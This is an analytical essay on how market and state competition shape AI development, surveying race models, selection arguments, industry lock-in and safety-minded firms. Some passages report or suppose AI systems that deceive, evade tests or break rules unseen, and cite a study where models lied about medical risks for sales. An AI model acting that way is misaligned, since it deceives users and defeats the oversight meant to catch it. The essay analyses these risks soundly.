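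So far, the market has developed as Branwen expected. Bengio and colleagues found that the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them. Chan and colleagues add that a more agentic system needs less paid supervision and can search a wider range of solutions. For example, in 2016 Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, baffled onlookers with a move against the champion Lee Sedol and went on to win.

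Armed forces have similar incentives. A commander may believe that an enemy not slowed by human decision-makers will have the advantage, and one country's move towards autonomy may make others follow. Chan and colleagues note that the British defence AI strategy places no special oversight on more agentic systems, because it regulates a technology's effects rather than its nature. They also list scientific curiosity and prestige among the reasons for building agents. These motives could persist under almost any funder, since a university laboratory may want to build the first machine of its kind as much as a company does.

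However, demand for autonomous systems is not the same as demand for dangerous ones. Someone who uses an AI to book travel wants it to finish without asking many questions, but also wants it not to spend more than they can afford. The claim that competition favours *poorly restrained* systems needs a further argument.

### Natural selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection can happen without genes if three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, the paper argues, because companies adapt them to different jobs, base new models on old designs and data, and copy whatever sells.

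Hendrycks expects the systems that spread fastest to be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. If one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has every option the first has and some others, so it will sometimes do better. Staff can also easily replace an AI that is separate from the rest of the business, but will put up with the faults of one that runs half of it, so over time more of the surviving systems will be difficult to remove.

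The argument rests on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the strength of the trait in a system, *w* is the number of successors the system has, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right represents selection and is positive when systems with more of the trait have more successors. The second term is the change in the trait between a system and its successors, weighted by the number of successors.

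Suppose one AI agent in ten is willing to break rules when it expects to get away with it. If these agents leave 20% more copies than the others in each generation, they become the majority after 13 generations. If they leave 20% fewer, they fall below 1% after 11. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine the direction of selection, which depends on which agents customers keep. Developers can also retrain each new version to be more honest than the last, which makes the second term negative and may cancel out the selection.

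Hendrycks's evidence that selection favors risky systems comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, taught itself chess and other games, and was much harder to understand. Large language models then picked up skills that their developers had not planned or foreseen, including explaining how to make bombs. At each step developers gave up some control for better performance. But a laboratory without rivals would probably have done the same, since Deep Blue could play only chess. The history shows that researchers will accept opaque systems when these work better, but it is weaker evidence that rivalry drives them to do so.

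In another of Hendrycks's examples, competition instead removed the less safe product, because users could notice its problems. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had the advantage of a monopoly, but users left it partly because they found it slow, unstable and open to attack.

The selection argument is strongest for faults that users cannot notice. A system that agrees with its users' mistakes may do better than one that corrects them. A test for dishonesty will remove systems that lie clumsily and leave any that lie skilfully. Even careful buyers and developers could therefore help to spread these faults through the systems they choose.

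### Failures that no single company causes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a collective version of the problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software companies start selling tools that automate management. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every firm automates. The automated firms trade mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow, and produce goods so cheaply that nobody can convince a court that consumers have been harmed. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

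Critch then varies the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In a second version, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms, and stricter countries relax their rules in response. Critch compares this kind of process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is in front. Fixing or closing one company would therefore not be enough, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each system safe.

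The story has a gap, though, because software that faithfully served each firm's owners would have no reason to destroy the air they breathe. It could warn the board, or keep making money and spend some of it on keeping the owners alive. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque products of their early training, which suggests that the software was never faithful. In a more convincing version, each board would tell its software to stop consulting it because meetings slow the firm down, even though it privately wished every firm would hold more of them. The owners would then lose control even though the software obeyed them, but they could prevent this by agreeing to slow down together.

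### When states start to race

The rivals in these arguments are mostly companies. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when states would join in, and conclude that they could do so suddenly. Their reasoning depends on whether money can buy progress. If the American government had spent 40% of national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to work on. By 1942 physicists had divided the task into parts that separate teams could work on at the same time. Levin and Maas call the equivalent period for AGI a "runway", when the main ideas are in place and a huge engineering project could build AGI within a few years.

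Before the runway appears, no amount of spending would bring AGI close, so a state gains little by breaking an agreement on AI. Once it appears, the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. Each government may also reason that its rivals can sprint for AGI too, and begin its own sprint early in case they have already started. This could happen even if no government had wanted to use AGI aggressively. An agreement that had worked for years might then collapse within months, so a long record of cooperation would be poor evidence that the agreement will last.

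Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that the runway probably lay ahead, though it might already have begun or might never come. One of their signals was the amount of money being spent. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American national income at their peaks, or roughly $80 billion a year in 2020 terms. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas expected $80 billion a year to be beyond private companies. The five biggest builders now plan to spend up to ten times that amount in a single year. Some of that spending is for serving existing customers, and investors can be wrong, but its scale suggests that many of them believe the runway has been reached. Levin and Maas predicted the rush better than they predicted who would fund it, since companies began the sprint rather than governments.

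*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. It would also make the two countries less likely to cooperate on safety research, and would encourage secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy can reduce the danger by hiding how close the race is. But they add that it can also make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need to reach an agreement.

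### If safety also helps a team win

In many industries, some precautions protect a company's profits, but the race model treats every precaution as a handicap. Carlsmith observes that nobody would make much money from household robots that killed people's cats. The faults that brought down two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company about $20 billion directly and more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete to be first, yet the law, the courts and the market have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety.

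A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that only a fraction *k* of a team's safety work slows it down, because the rest makes its product better. The score becomes *c* − *ks*, and the same derivation gives

*s* = μ/(*nek*), capped at 1.

With five teams and μ = *e* = 1, safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 if half of the safety work does not slow a team down. If four fifths of it does not, all five teams choose complete safety, so competition does no harm in the model, even between bitter enemies.

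Safety work can pay in this way only if buyers notice the result. Customers will soon find out that an AI deletes files, but not that it would behave badly in a situation that has never come up. Carlsmith therefore worries less about plainly unreliable systems, which nobody will want, than about systems that do well in every test and become hard to resist. For the rarest and worst failures, *k* may stay close to 1.

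The original model also makes the optimistic assumption that any team causing a disaster loses the whole prize, which gives teams a strong reason to be careful. A real company might profit from a system whose harm falls mostly on other people.

### If rivals can bargain

Teams in the model choose their safety levels separately and cannot make promises, which leaves all of them worse off. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, each has a 50% chance of winning and then a 50% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, each would expect 0.5. A team that secretly broke the promise would do best with a safety level of about 0.82, which would raise its payoff only to 0.54.

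With five teams, an agreement would raise each one's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.2, but a team that broke it alone could get 0.36. Extra rivals therefore make an agreement more valuable but harder to keep. This supports Armstrong and colleagues' advice to encourage teams to merge. The players in the 2026 experiment seemed to respond to what their opponents had just done, so if rivals can see each other's precautions, one side's caution might encourage the other's.

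In this model, inspectors who check on safety may also reveal which team is ahead. If the agreement then breaks down, the two teams will race with full information and a 67% risk of disaster, compared with 50% if they had lacked that information. Inspectors would avoid this problem if they could confirm that a company had taken its precautions without publishing how capable its AI models were.

Bengio and colleagues regard global coordination as the only way out of such a contest. They hope that safer systems, such as their proposed non-agentic "Scientist AI", would make coordination easier by offering many of the same benefits. Rivals could also reduce their enmity by agreeing to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the race model to study firms' promises to give up part of any extraordinary profits.

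Who pays for AI matters more here than the original diagnosis suggests. An investor with equal stakes in two laboratories has little reason to care which of them wins, and could press both to work more slowly. If such investors reduced enmity among five teams from 1 to 0.5, the risk would fall from 80% to 60% in the case where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. The same investor might also press both laboratories to raise prices, which is one reason competition authorities distrust shared ownership.

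## The view that industry settled too early on one kind of AI

Competing companies tend to copy whatever put the leader ahead, and some AI researchers think this has happened with the field's methods. Language models began to sell before anyone had tried the alternatives at a similar scale, and most of the money then went into making larger language models. If these critics are right, even a company with good aims and no rivals could be spending billions on a design that will never be generally intelligent.

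The critics disagree about which part of the design is the mistake. A language model combines several choices that a laboratory could change separately: the transformer network, the backpropagation algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, the task of predicting the next word, and fixing the weights before release. A system that changed only one of these could therefore satisfy one critic but not the others.

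### How chips can pick a winner

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the history of computing to show how chips and software can determine which research ideas succeed. The current example began with graphics chips (GPUs), which engineers designed for video games. Drawing each frame requires the same simple calculations for a huge number of points, so GPUs do thousands of calculations at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) handles more varied instructions but does far fewer calculations at a time.

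Neural networks happen to need the same kind of arithmetic as games. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, and when many inputs arrive together this means multiplying two matrices, *A* and *B*. Each entry in the result is

*C*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *A*ᵢₖ*B*ₖⱼ.

A GPU can calculate many entries of a matrix product at the same time because no entry depends on another. Fetching numbers from memory is slow, but the GPU can use each number many times. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications but only 2*n*² input numbers, so the chip uses each number *n* times.

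The transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. In training, it processes all the words of a passage together, whereas the recurrent networks it replaced had to process them in order, one at a time. As neural networks became profitable, Nvidia added circuits for matrix multiplication to its GPUs, and in 2022 it introduced a "Transformer Engine" designed for transformers. Programmers also wrote faster software for them. A new design now has to compete with years of this tuning as well as with the transformer itself, so the field shows the increasing returns in Arthur's model.

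Hooker's historical examples show that a good idea can go unused for a long time because suitable hardware or software doesn't exist. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837, but nobody could make the parts precisely enough, and the first working machines depended on electronics that engineers had developed for radio and radar. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow to train networks with many layers. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical reasoning but made neural networks awkward to write.

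A more recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs, because some of its steps are not large matrix multiplications. Researchers therefore find it hard to tell whether the design is flawed or just poorly suited to GPUs. Hooker concedes that her argument faces this problem generally, since nobody can rerun the history of computing with different chips.

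The history of neural networks supports both sides. The field lost decades, but neural networks won out after video game players had paid for suitable chips. A design that suits the available chips is also more useful to anyone who has to use them. The hardware lottery does lasting harm only if some other design would have been worth the cost of building new chips.

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, thinks that several architectures would be better than one. Different areas of the brain have different structures, whereas engineers apply the transformer to almost everything. To process an image of 224 by 224 pixels, they cut it into 196 patches and treat the patches like words. Convolutional networks, whose structure reflects how images are organised, had already learned to recognise objects from much less data. But transformers overtook them on standard tests once researchers had enough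 images, so this example shows that transformers use data inefficiently, not that they reach a limit.

### Why laboratories copy one another

Cheap computing explains why small laboratories use transformers better than it explains why companies such as Google do, since they can afford to design their own chips. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, blames the companies' habits. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026 he called the industry a "monoculture". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he argues that every laboratory poaches the same engineers and pursues the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating.

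LeCun bases part of this charge on his 12 years at Meta, where he founded the research laboratory FAIR. Its staff began work on "world models", which predict what will happen in the physical world, and he says that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, supported them. But LeCun told the Financial Times that the product teams chose safe, proven ideas over FAIR's new ones, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. After Meta released its Llama 4 language model in April 2025, it emerged that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved and hired a new group under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. LeCun called the newcomers "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that larger language models would lead to superintelligence.

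According to the French Tech Journal, a new unit called TBD Lab then drew FAIR into work on its short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun left in November 2025, saying that staying had become "politically difficult".

LeCun's account is not neutral, because he now chairs a competing company, AMI Labs, and resented having a less experienced manager at Meta. Still, it suggests that competition narrowed Meta's research. The company supported work on world models until it fell behind, then put its effort into catching up. LeCun was able to continue his work elsewhere. Abdullahi reports in *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* that he told Zuckerberg he could do it "faster, cheaper, and better" outside Meta. Investors, including Nvidia according to Observer, gave him more than $1 billion. A less famous researcher with an equally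 unusual idea would have had a harder time raising money.

Khurram Javed founded the start-up Oak Lab with the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that any new approach will perform worse than language models before it performs better, and that the big laboratories are too "locked into a product" to accept this. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, Goertzel says that transformers work and companies can still get a great deal more out of them, so improving them looks sensible to shareholders. Having lived in Hong Kong for ten years, he thinks the habit of doubling down on whatever works is even stronger in China.

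Fletcher and Khan suggest that staff carry methods from one company to another. If a few laboratories keep hiring from the same small labour market, their designs, tests, data and ideas about safety may become more alike. Researchers would then favour small improvements over new methods that might disappoint customers at first. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is thin. For example, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to help it obtain books. This shows that staff can bring expertise in gathering data to a new employer, but it doesn't show that they also bring network designs.

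The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek recruited mostly from domestic universities and still built transformers, so a design can evidently spread without much exchange of staff, probably through published papers. People who change jobs can also bring unusual ideas. David Silver, for example, studied reinforcement learning under Sutton and later led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to check whether two laboratories' methods become more alike after staff move between them, and whether this happens faster than between laboratories that only read the same papers.

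### Predicting consequences instead of words

LeCun thinks language models lack a way to predict what their actions will do. He gave his definition of a world model in a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes: given the present state of the world and an action that the system imagines taking, the model predicts the next state. In symbols, it learns a function *f* such that

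*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *s* is the state and *a* the action. To plan, the system imagines several sequences of actions, uses *f* to predict where each would lead, discards any that break a safety rule, and takes the one that ends closest to its goal.

LeCun argues that text is easier to predict than video because a language has a limited number of words, while a camera records endless detail that nobody could predict. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese news report from June 2026, gives his example of an open bottle full of water. Someone who pushes it knows that it may fall, but not in which direction or how each drop will catch the light. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next state and ignores such details. In March 2026 researchers published LeWorldModel, a JEPA system with only 15 million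 parameters. In an encouraging result on a very small problem, it succeeded in 96% of attempts at a simulated task of pushing a block into place, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods.

The same report includes a question that several language models got wrong, which was whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. They recommended walking because it was so close, even though the car has to be there too. Companies can train a model to avoid a mistake like this once they know about it, so one wrong answer is weak evidence about the limits of the method. LeCun also accepts that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, and would keep them to handle language within a larger system.

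LeCun's objection is weakest for software, where a model can often try something, see the result and undo it. It matters more for a robot, which may not get a second attempt. JEPA also departs less from the industry's approach than the word "monoculture" suggests. Meta's version for video, V-JEPA, is built from transformers and runs on GPUs, so LeCun is mainly changing the task that the network learns.

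In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun points out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive within hours. A language model that could do both after more training of the current kind would prove him wrong. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because companies already train their models on images and video, and LeCun could call any successful robot's software a world model.

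According to 鉅亨網, he also expects everyone to agree by early 2027 that the field needs a new approach, though he does not expect the field to have found one by then.

### Learning after release

Goertzel's main complaint is that transformers do not keep learning. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he says that they start each new interaction with the same parameters, and calls the industry's "copying GPT" a waste of resources. A chatbot can store notes about a user and read them next time, but its weights do not change. Goertzel acknowledges that researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are looking for designs that learn continually, so his charge that the industry is betting everything on one approach is too strong.

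He attributes part of the problem to backpropagation, because the practical ways of using it at scale train the whole network at once. He prefers predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself to reduce its own errors, so learning never has to stop. By his account, no big technology company has formed a group to scale this up. He admits that nobody has made it work at a huge scale, though his own team is trying. He would be wrong to blame backpropagation if a transformer could use it to pick up new skills every day without losing old ones.

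Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues more broadly that machines should keep learning because the world contains far more than any collection of text or any simulation, so a system will always meet things its makers did not prepare it for. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. A company could hire experts to simulate the echoes, but if the drone learned from its own flights, it would not need experts for the next task. Sutton calls language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

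The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns from one new example damages what it already knew. Sutton thinks this is curable. In ordinary training, each weight *w*ᵢ moves a little in the direction that reduces the error *L*. Sutton would give every weight its own step size, αᵢ:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − αᵢ ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ.

The network would learn the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, protecting old knowledge, while a few weights stayed free to change. He would also keep adding fresh units with random weights so the network did not run out of new material to learn with. Javed says a company could not add these methods to an existing model and would have to train a new one from the start.

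Hooker's argument also applies here. A system that learns from one observation at a time multiplies its weights by a single column of numbers, so the chip uses each weight only once per fetch. Current hardware strongly favours training on large batches, which could make a method like Sutton's look worse than it is.

Silver and Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI should learn from experience, because a system that learns from people's ratings cannot discover that an idea its raters dislike would have worked. They wanted rewards to come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks. Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof-checking program. Companies have since adopted much of this advice and train language models by trial and error on mathematics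 and code. They still freeze the weights before release, though Javed notes that the programming tool Cursor updates one of its models with batches of user data.

Researchers disagree about how hard the rest will be. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a huge obstacle and that Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, agrees, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the problem may be solvable. Continual learning may also be unnecessary. If a model with fixed weights, using only its notes, could do a changing job for several years as well as a person who learned along the way, Sutton would be wrong about what intelligence requires.

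Language models also make it faster to test other approaches to AI. Goertzel told Info-Tech Research Group that he had used them to write about ten programs before breakfast, each testing a version of a new algorithm. He estimates that they have made such work 20 to 50 times faster. This effect works against lock-in, but Arthur's model does not include it, because in that model adopting one technology never makes the other more attractive.

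### Chollet's lost years

In June 2024, François Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their most advanced research, and that language models had drawn attention away from other approaches to AI.

Chollet thought such models mostly applied patterns they had stored in training. He wanted systems that could put together a new program for each unfamiliar problem, using neural networks to guide the search for it. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Six months after his remark, OpenAI's o3 model solved most of the puzzles in the original version. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough and credited it to the model's search through possible lines of reasoning. His doubts about plain language models may have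 been justified, but OpenAI, which he had blamed for the delay, had found a way around the limits he described. A model that learned wholly new tasks from as few examples as a person needs, without such a search, would refute his technical view.

The estimate of five to ten years is harder to defend. If language models lead to AGI in 2028, the estimate implies that researchers would have reached it by another route between 2018 and 2023, on much weaker chips and mostly before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. If language models stall instead, the estimate depends on what investors would have done with their money without ChatGPT. Many of them became interested in AI because of it, and might otherwise have put little into any kind of AI research.

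## The view that the market leads to general and controllable AI anyway

Optimists about the market make two separate claims. The first is that buyers will want flexible systems, whichever design comes first, and that their demand will lead developers to general AI. The second is that customers pay for systems that do what they ask, so companies seeking profit will also fund alignment. Either claim could be true without the other, since a market could produce very general systems that nobody can control, or controllable systems that never become general.

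### Why buyers might end up paying for generality

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that firms replace workers when a machine can do their job about as well for less money. But narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign to do a different task, so firms automate the work that stays the same and keep people for the work that changes. As automation spreads, machines' lack of adaptability becomes the main limit on further automation, which gives buyers more reason to pay for a machine that can learn new jobs without a redesign.

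Suppose a company spends $80 of every $100 on routine work and $20 on work that keeps changing, and narrow software then cuts the cost of the routine work by 90%. The total falls to $28, of which the changing work is 71%. A machine that halved the cost of the changing work would save $10, the same as it would have before the narrow software. The company has more reason to buy that machine if it uses its savings to expand. Once it is spending $100 again, about $71 goes to the changing work, and the machine saves $36. The argument is therefore strongest in markets that grow as prices fall.

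It also applies to buyers other than companies. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a report in which the US Air Force's chief scientist found that reducing the need for manpower had the greatest potential to cut costs.

Language technology has since moved in the direction they predicted. Developers used to train a system for one job, such as translation, on examples that people had labelled. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this changed with transformers, when a model trained only to predict the next piece of text turned out to be able to do a vast range of tasks. This surprised researchers, so customers can't have asked for it. Demand is therefore a better explanation of why companies later spent so much on general models than of how they found them.

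### Sutton's bitter lesson

Developers may also have a technical reason to choose general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after a decade. Methods based on search or learning can use all of it, so they can overtake programs that mostly need more experts to improve.

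Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs won at Go 20 years later using search and learning from self-play. In the 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. DARPA had supported both approaches, and the more general one performed better.

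Sutton's lesson supports optimism about the market less than it may seem to. A general method need not produce a general system, since a program that learns Go by playing itself may be unable to do anything else. Sutton also lists successes but leaves out the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed. Hooker pointed out that which methods can use cheap computation depends partly on the chips. Sutton himself does not think the lesson ends with the transformer.

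### Convergence or imitation

Leading laboratories in the United States and China build transformers and train them in similar ways. Their agreement adds little evidence that this recipe is the best one available, because they did not arrive at it separately. Chinese researchers read American papers, both groups compete on many of the same benchmarks, and both have relied heavily on Nvidia's chips.

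Reasoning models are a less clear case. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had used reinforcement learning to train it. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's success that such a model was possible but had to work out much of the method itself. American export controls had limited Chinese companies to weaker chips, and DeepSeek responded by changing the transformer to need less memory and computation rather than replacing it. A moderate change in hardware evidently does not make developers abandon the transformer, though the weaker chips were still Nvidia GPUs.

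Imitation can be sensible, since a laboratory that copied a bad design would lose money, but in Arthur's model every newcomer has a good reason to copy the leader and all of them can still end up with the worse technology. The evidence for convergence is better for learning from data in general than for the transformer, because researchers in chess, speech and vision gave up hand-built knowledge at different times and on different machines.

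### When obedience sold better than size

The best historical case for the claim that profit pays for alignment is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and this is not the same as following instructions. When someone asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it continued with four multiple-choice answers and did not pick one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI changed this in three steps:

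1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. This step used 31,000 prompts.

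Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so commercial demand helped to define what the model learned. The contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the model should have used only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

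The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, excluding the cost of the contractors. A company that wanted satisfied customers could therefore gain more from aligning a model than from making it 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that would tempt developers to leave a model unaligned. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but mixing GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step recovered most of the loss.

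However, customers were mainly buying models that did what they were told. The models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's customers may want different things from the people who use their products. For example, a business might want a model that keeps people on its website longer than they would like.

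Competition might protect those people even if no company has quite their interests at heart. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI models, each of which serves its own company's aims. The user can do as well as with a perfectly aligned model, provided that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to the user's own:

*u* ≈ λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

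where *u* is the user's utility, *u*ᵢ is the utility of company *i*, and the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, someone choosing investments could compare an adviser that earns commission on shares with one that earns it on bonds. But if every company profits from longer conversations, no weighting can remove that shared bias. A market with many sellers helps users only if the sellers differ in the right ways.

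### The case for safety-minded firms at the frontier

Customers may also want less caution than a developer thinks wise. Anthropic's founders started the company to take that problem seriously while competing for the same customers. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that they expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, possibly within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well.

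They argue that they should build such systems themselves because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Nobody can find out from a weak model whether a powerful one would deceive its developers. Advanced models are expensive, so the company needs investors and paying customers. Rivals may also copy a leading company's safety practices to avoid losing staff and customers, and governments may take its advice more seriously. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal of giving policymakers a practical way to manage AI risks across the industry.

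The research part of this argument is more convincing, although a rival could also give outside researchers access to its models. Anthropic's influence on its rivals is harder to establish. *Two Anthropics*, a commentary from August 2026, observes that rival laboratories may have adopted similar safety frameworks in response to the same pressure from regulators. Better evidence would be a practice that rivals adopted soon after Anthropic did and before any government asked for it.

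Another difficulty is that a safety-minded firm is also one more competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic model, adding a team makes disaster more likely unless the new team feels less enmity than the rest. Anthropic's critics think it has fully joined the race. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays the charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI abilities. Anthropic later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier. Whatever its leaders intended, the strategy makes such a change likely. A company slightly behind its rivals has less revenue, worse models to study and less influence, so the same argument always favours catching up and then staying ahead.

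### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought the market could supply general AI without anyone building a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) calls this alternative "comprehensive AI services". He expected developers to automate AI research one task at a time, until a collection of systems could design, test and update a new AI service for almost any purpose. Together the services would be general, though each would have a limited job. A translation system, for instance, could contain more knowledge of chemistry and history than any human translator has and still only translate text.

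This also answers the bottleneck argument, because a customer with a new problem could order a new service rather than need one machine that adapts to everything. Drexler saw little commercial reason to build an agent that keeps modifying itself, since it would be harder to make and test. Developers could instead test the parts separately and have competing systems look for faults in one another's plans. He expected developers to remove work outside the assigned task as they made services more efficient, because such work would waste computing power.

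Drexler accepted that the need for speed would push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thought strategic decisions were different because they are less urgent, and because an AI system that could make an excellent decision could also offer an executive several excellent options. Branwen's argument that agents beat tools because people are slow is therefore weaker for strategic decisions, where an hour's delay matters little.

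Products sold in 2025 and 2026 fit parts of this account. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credits Drexler with predicting before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first appear as a set of services. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the best systems now combine several components, and that products described as "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks. Developers still separate training from use, and they have automated AI research step by step, without a program that rewrites itself.

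Drexler's expectation of many specialised systems has held up less well. One language model can now translate, write software, answer medical questions and plan a project, and he acknowledged in 2023 that this made general agents easier to build than he had thought. Agents have also improved quickly. *The Battle for The Agentic Enterprise* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had hardly worked before December 2025 and could now get through large, long tasks.

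This matters for safety because Drexler's translator was safe partly because all it did was translate. A general model used for translation is limited instead by its training, its instructions and the tools it can use, and a customer can often loosen the instructions or add tools in minutes. Drexler also warned that no sharp line separates services from agents, and he expected people to build AGI agents unless someone prevented it. Machines with the open-ended goal of making money would presumably find buyers, and Drexler singled them out as an especially difficult problem.

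### What buyers cannot see

Carlsmith's worry about faults that no test reveals applies to InstructGPT too, because its contractors could judge only the answers in front of them.

Even when a fault is easy to see, the person who sees it may not be the paying customer. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) gave eight models commercial instructions, such as to maximise sales, and had users ask about topics such as drug interactions or sugary supplements for a diabetic. Models lied about medical risks and discouraged users from consulting doctors. They were no less likely to comply when the possible harm was life-threatening than when it was minor. The scenarios were artificial, but the models were doing roughly what a paying business had asked for, so demand from businesses alone would not correct the behaviour.

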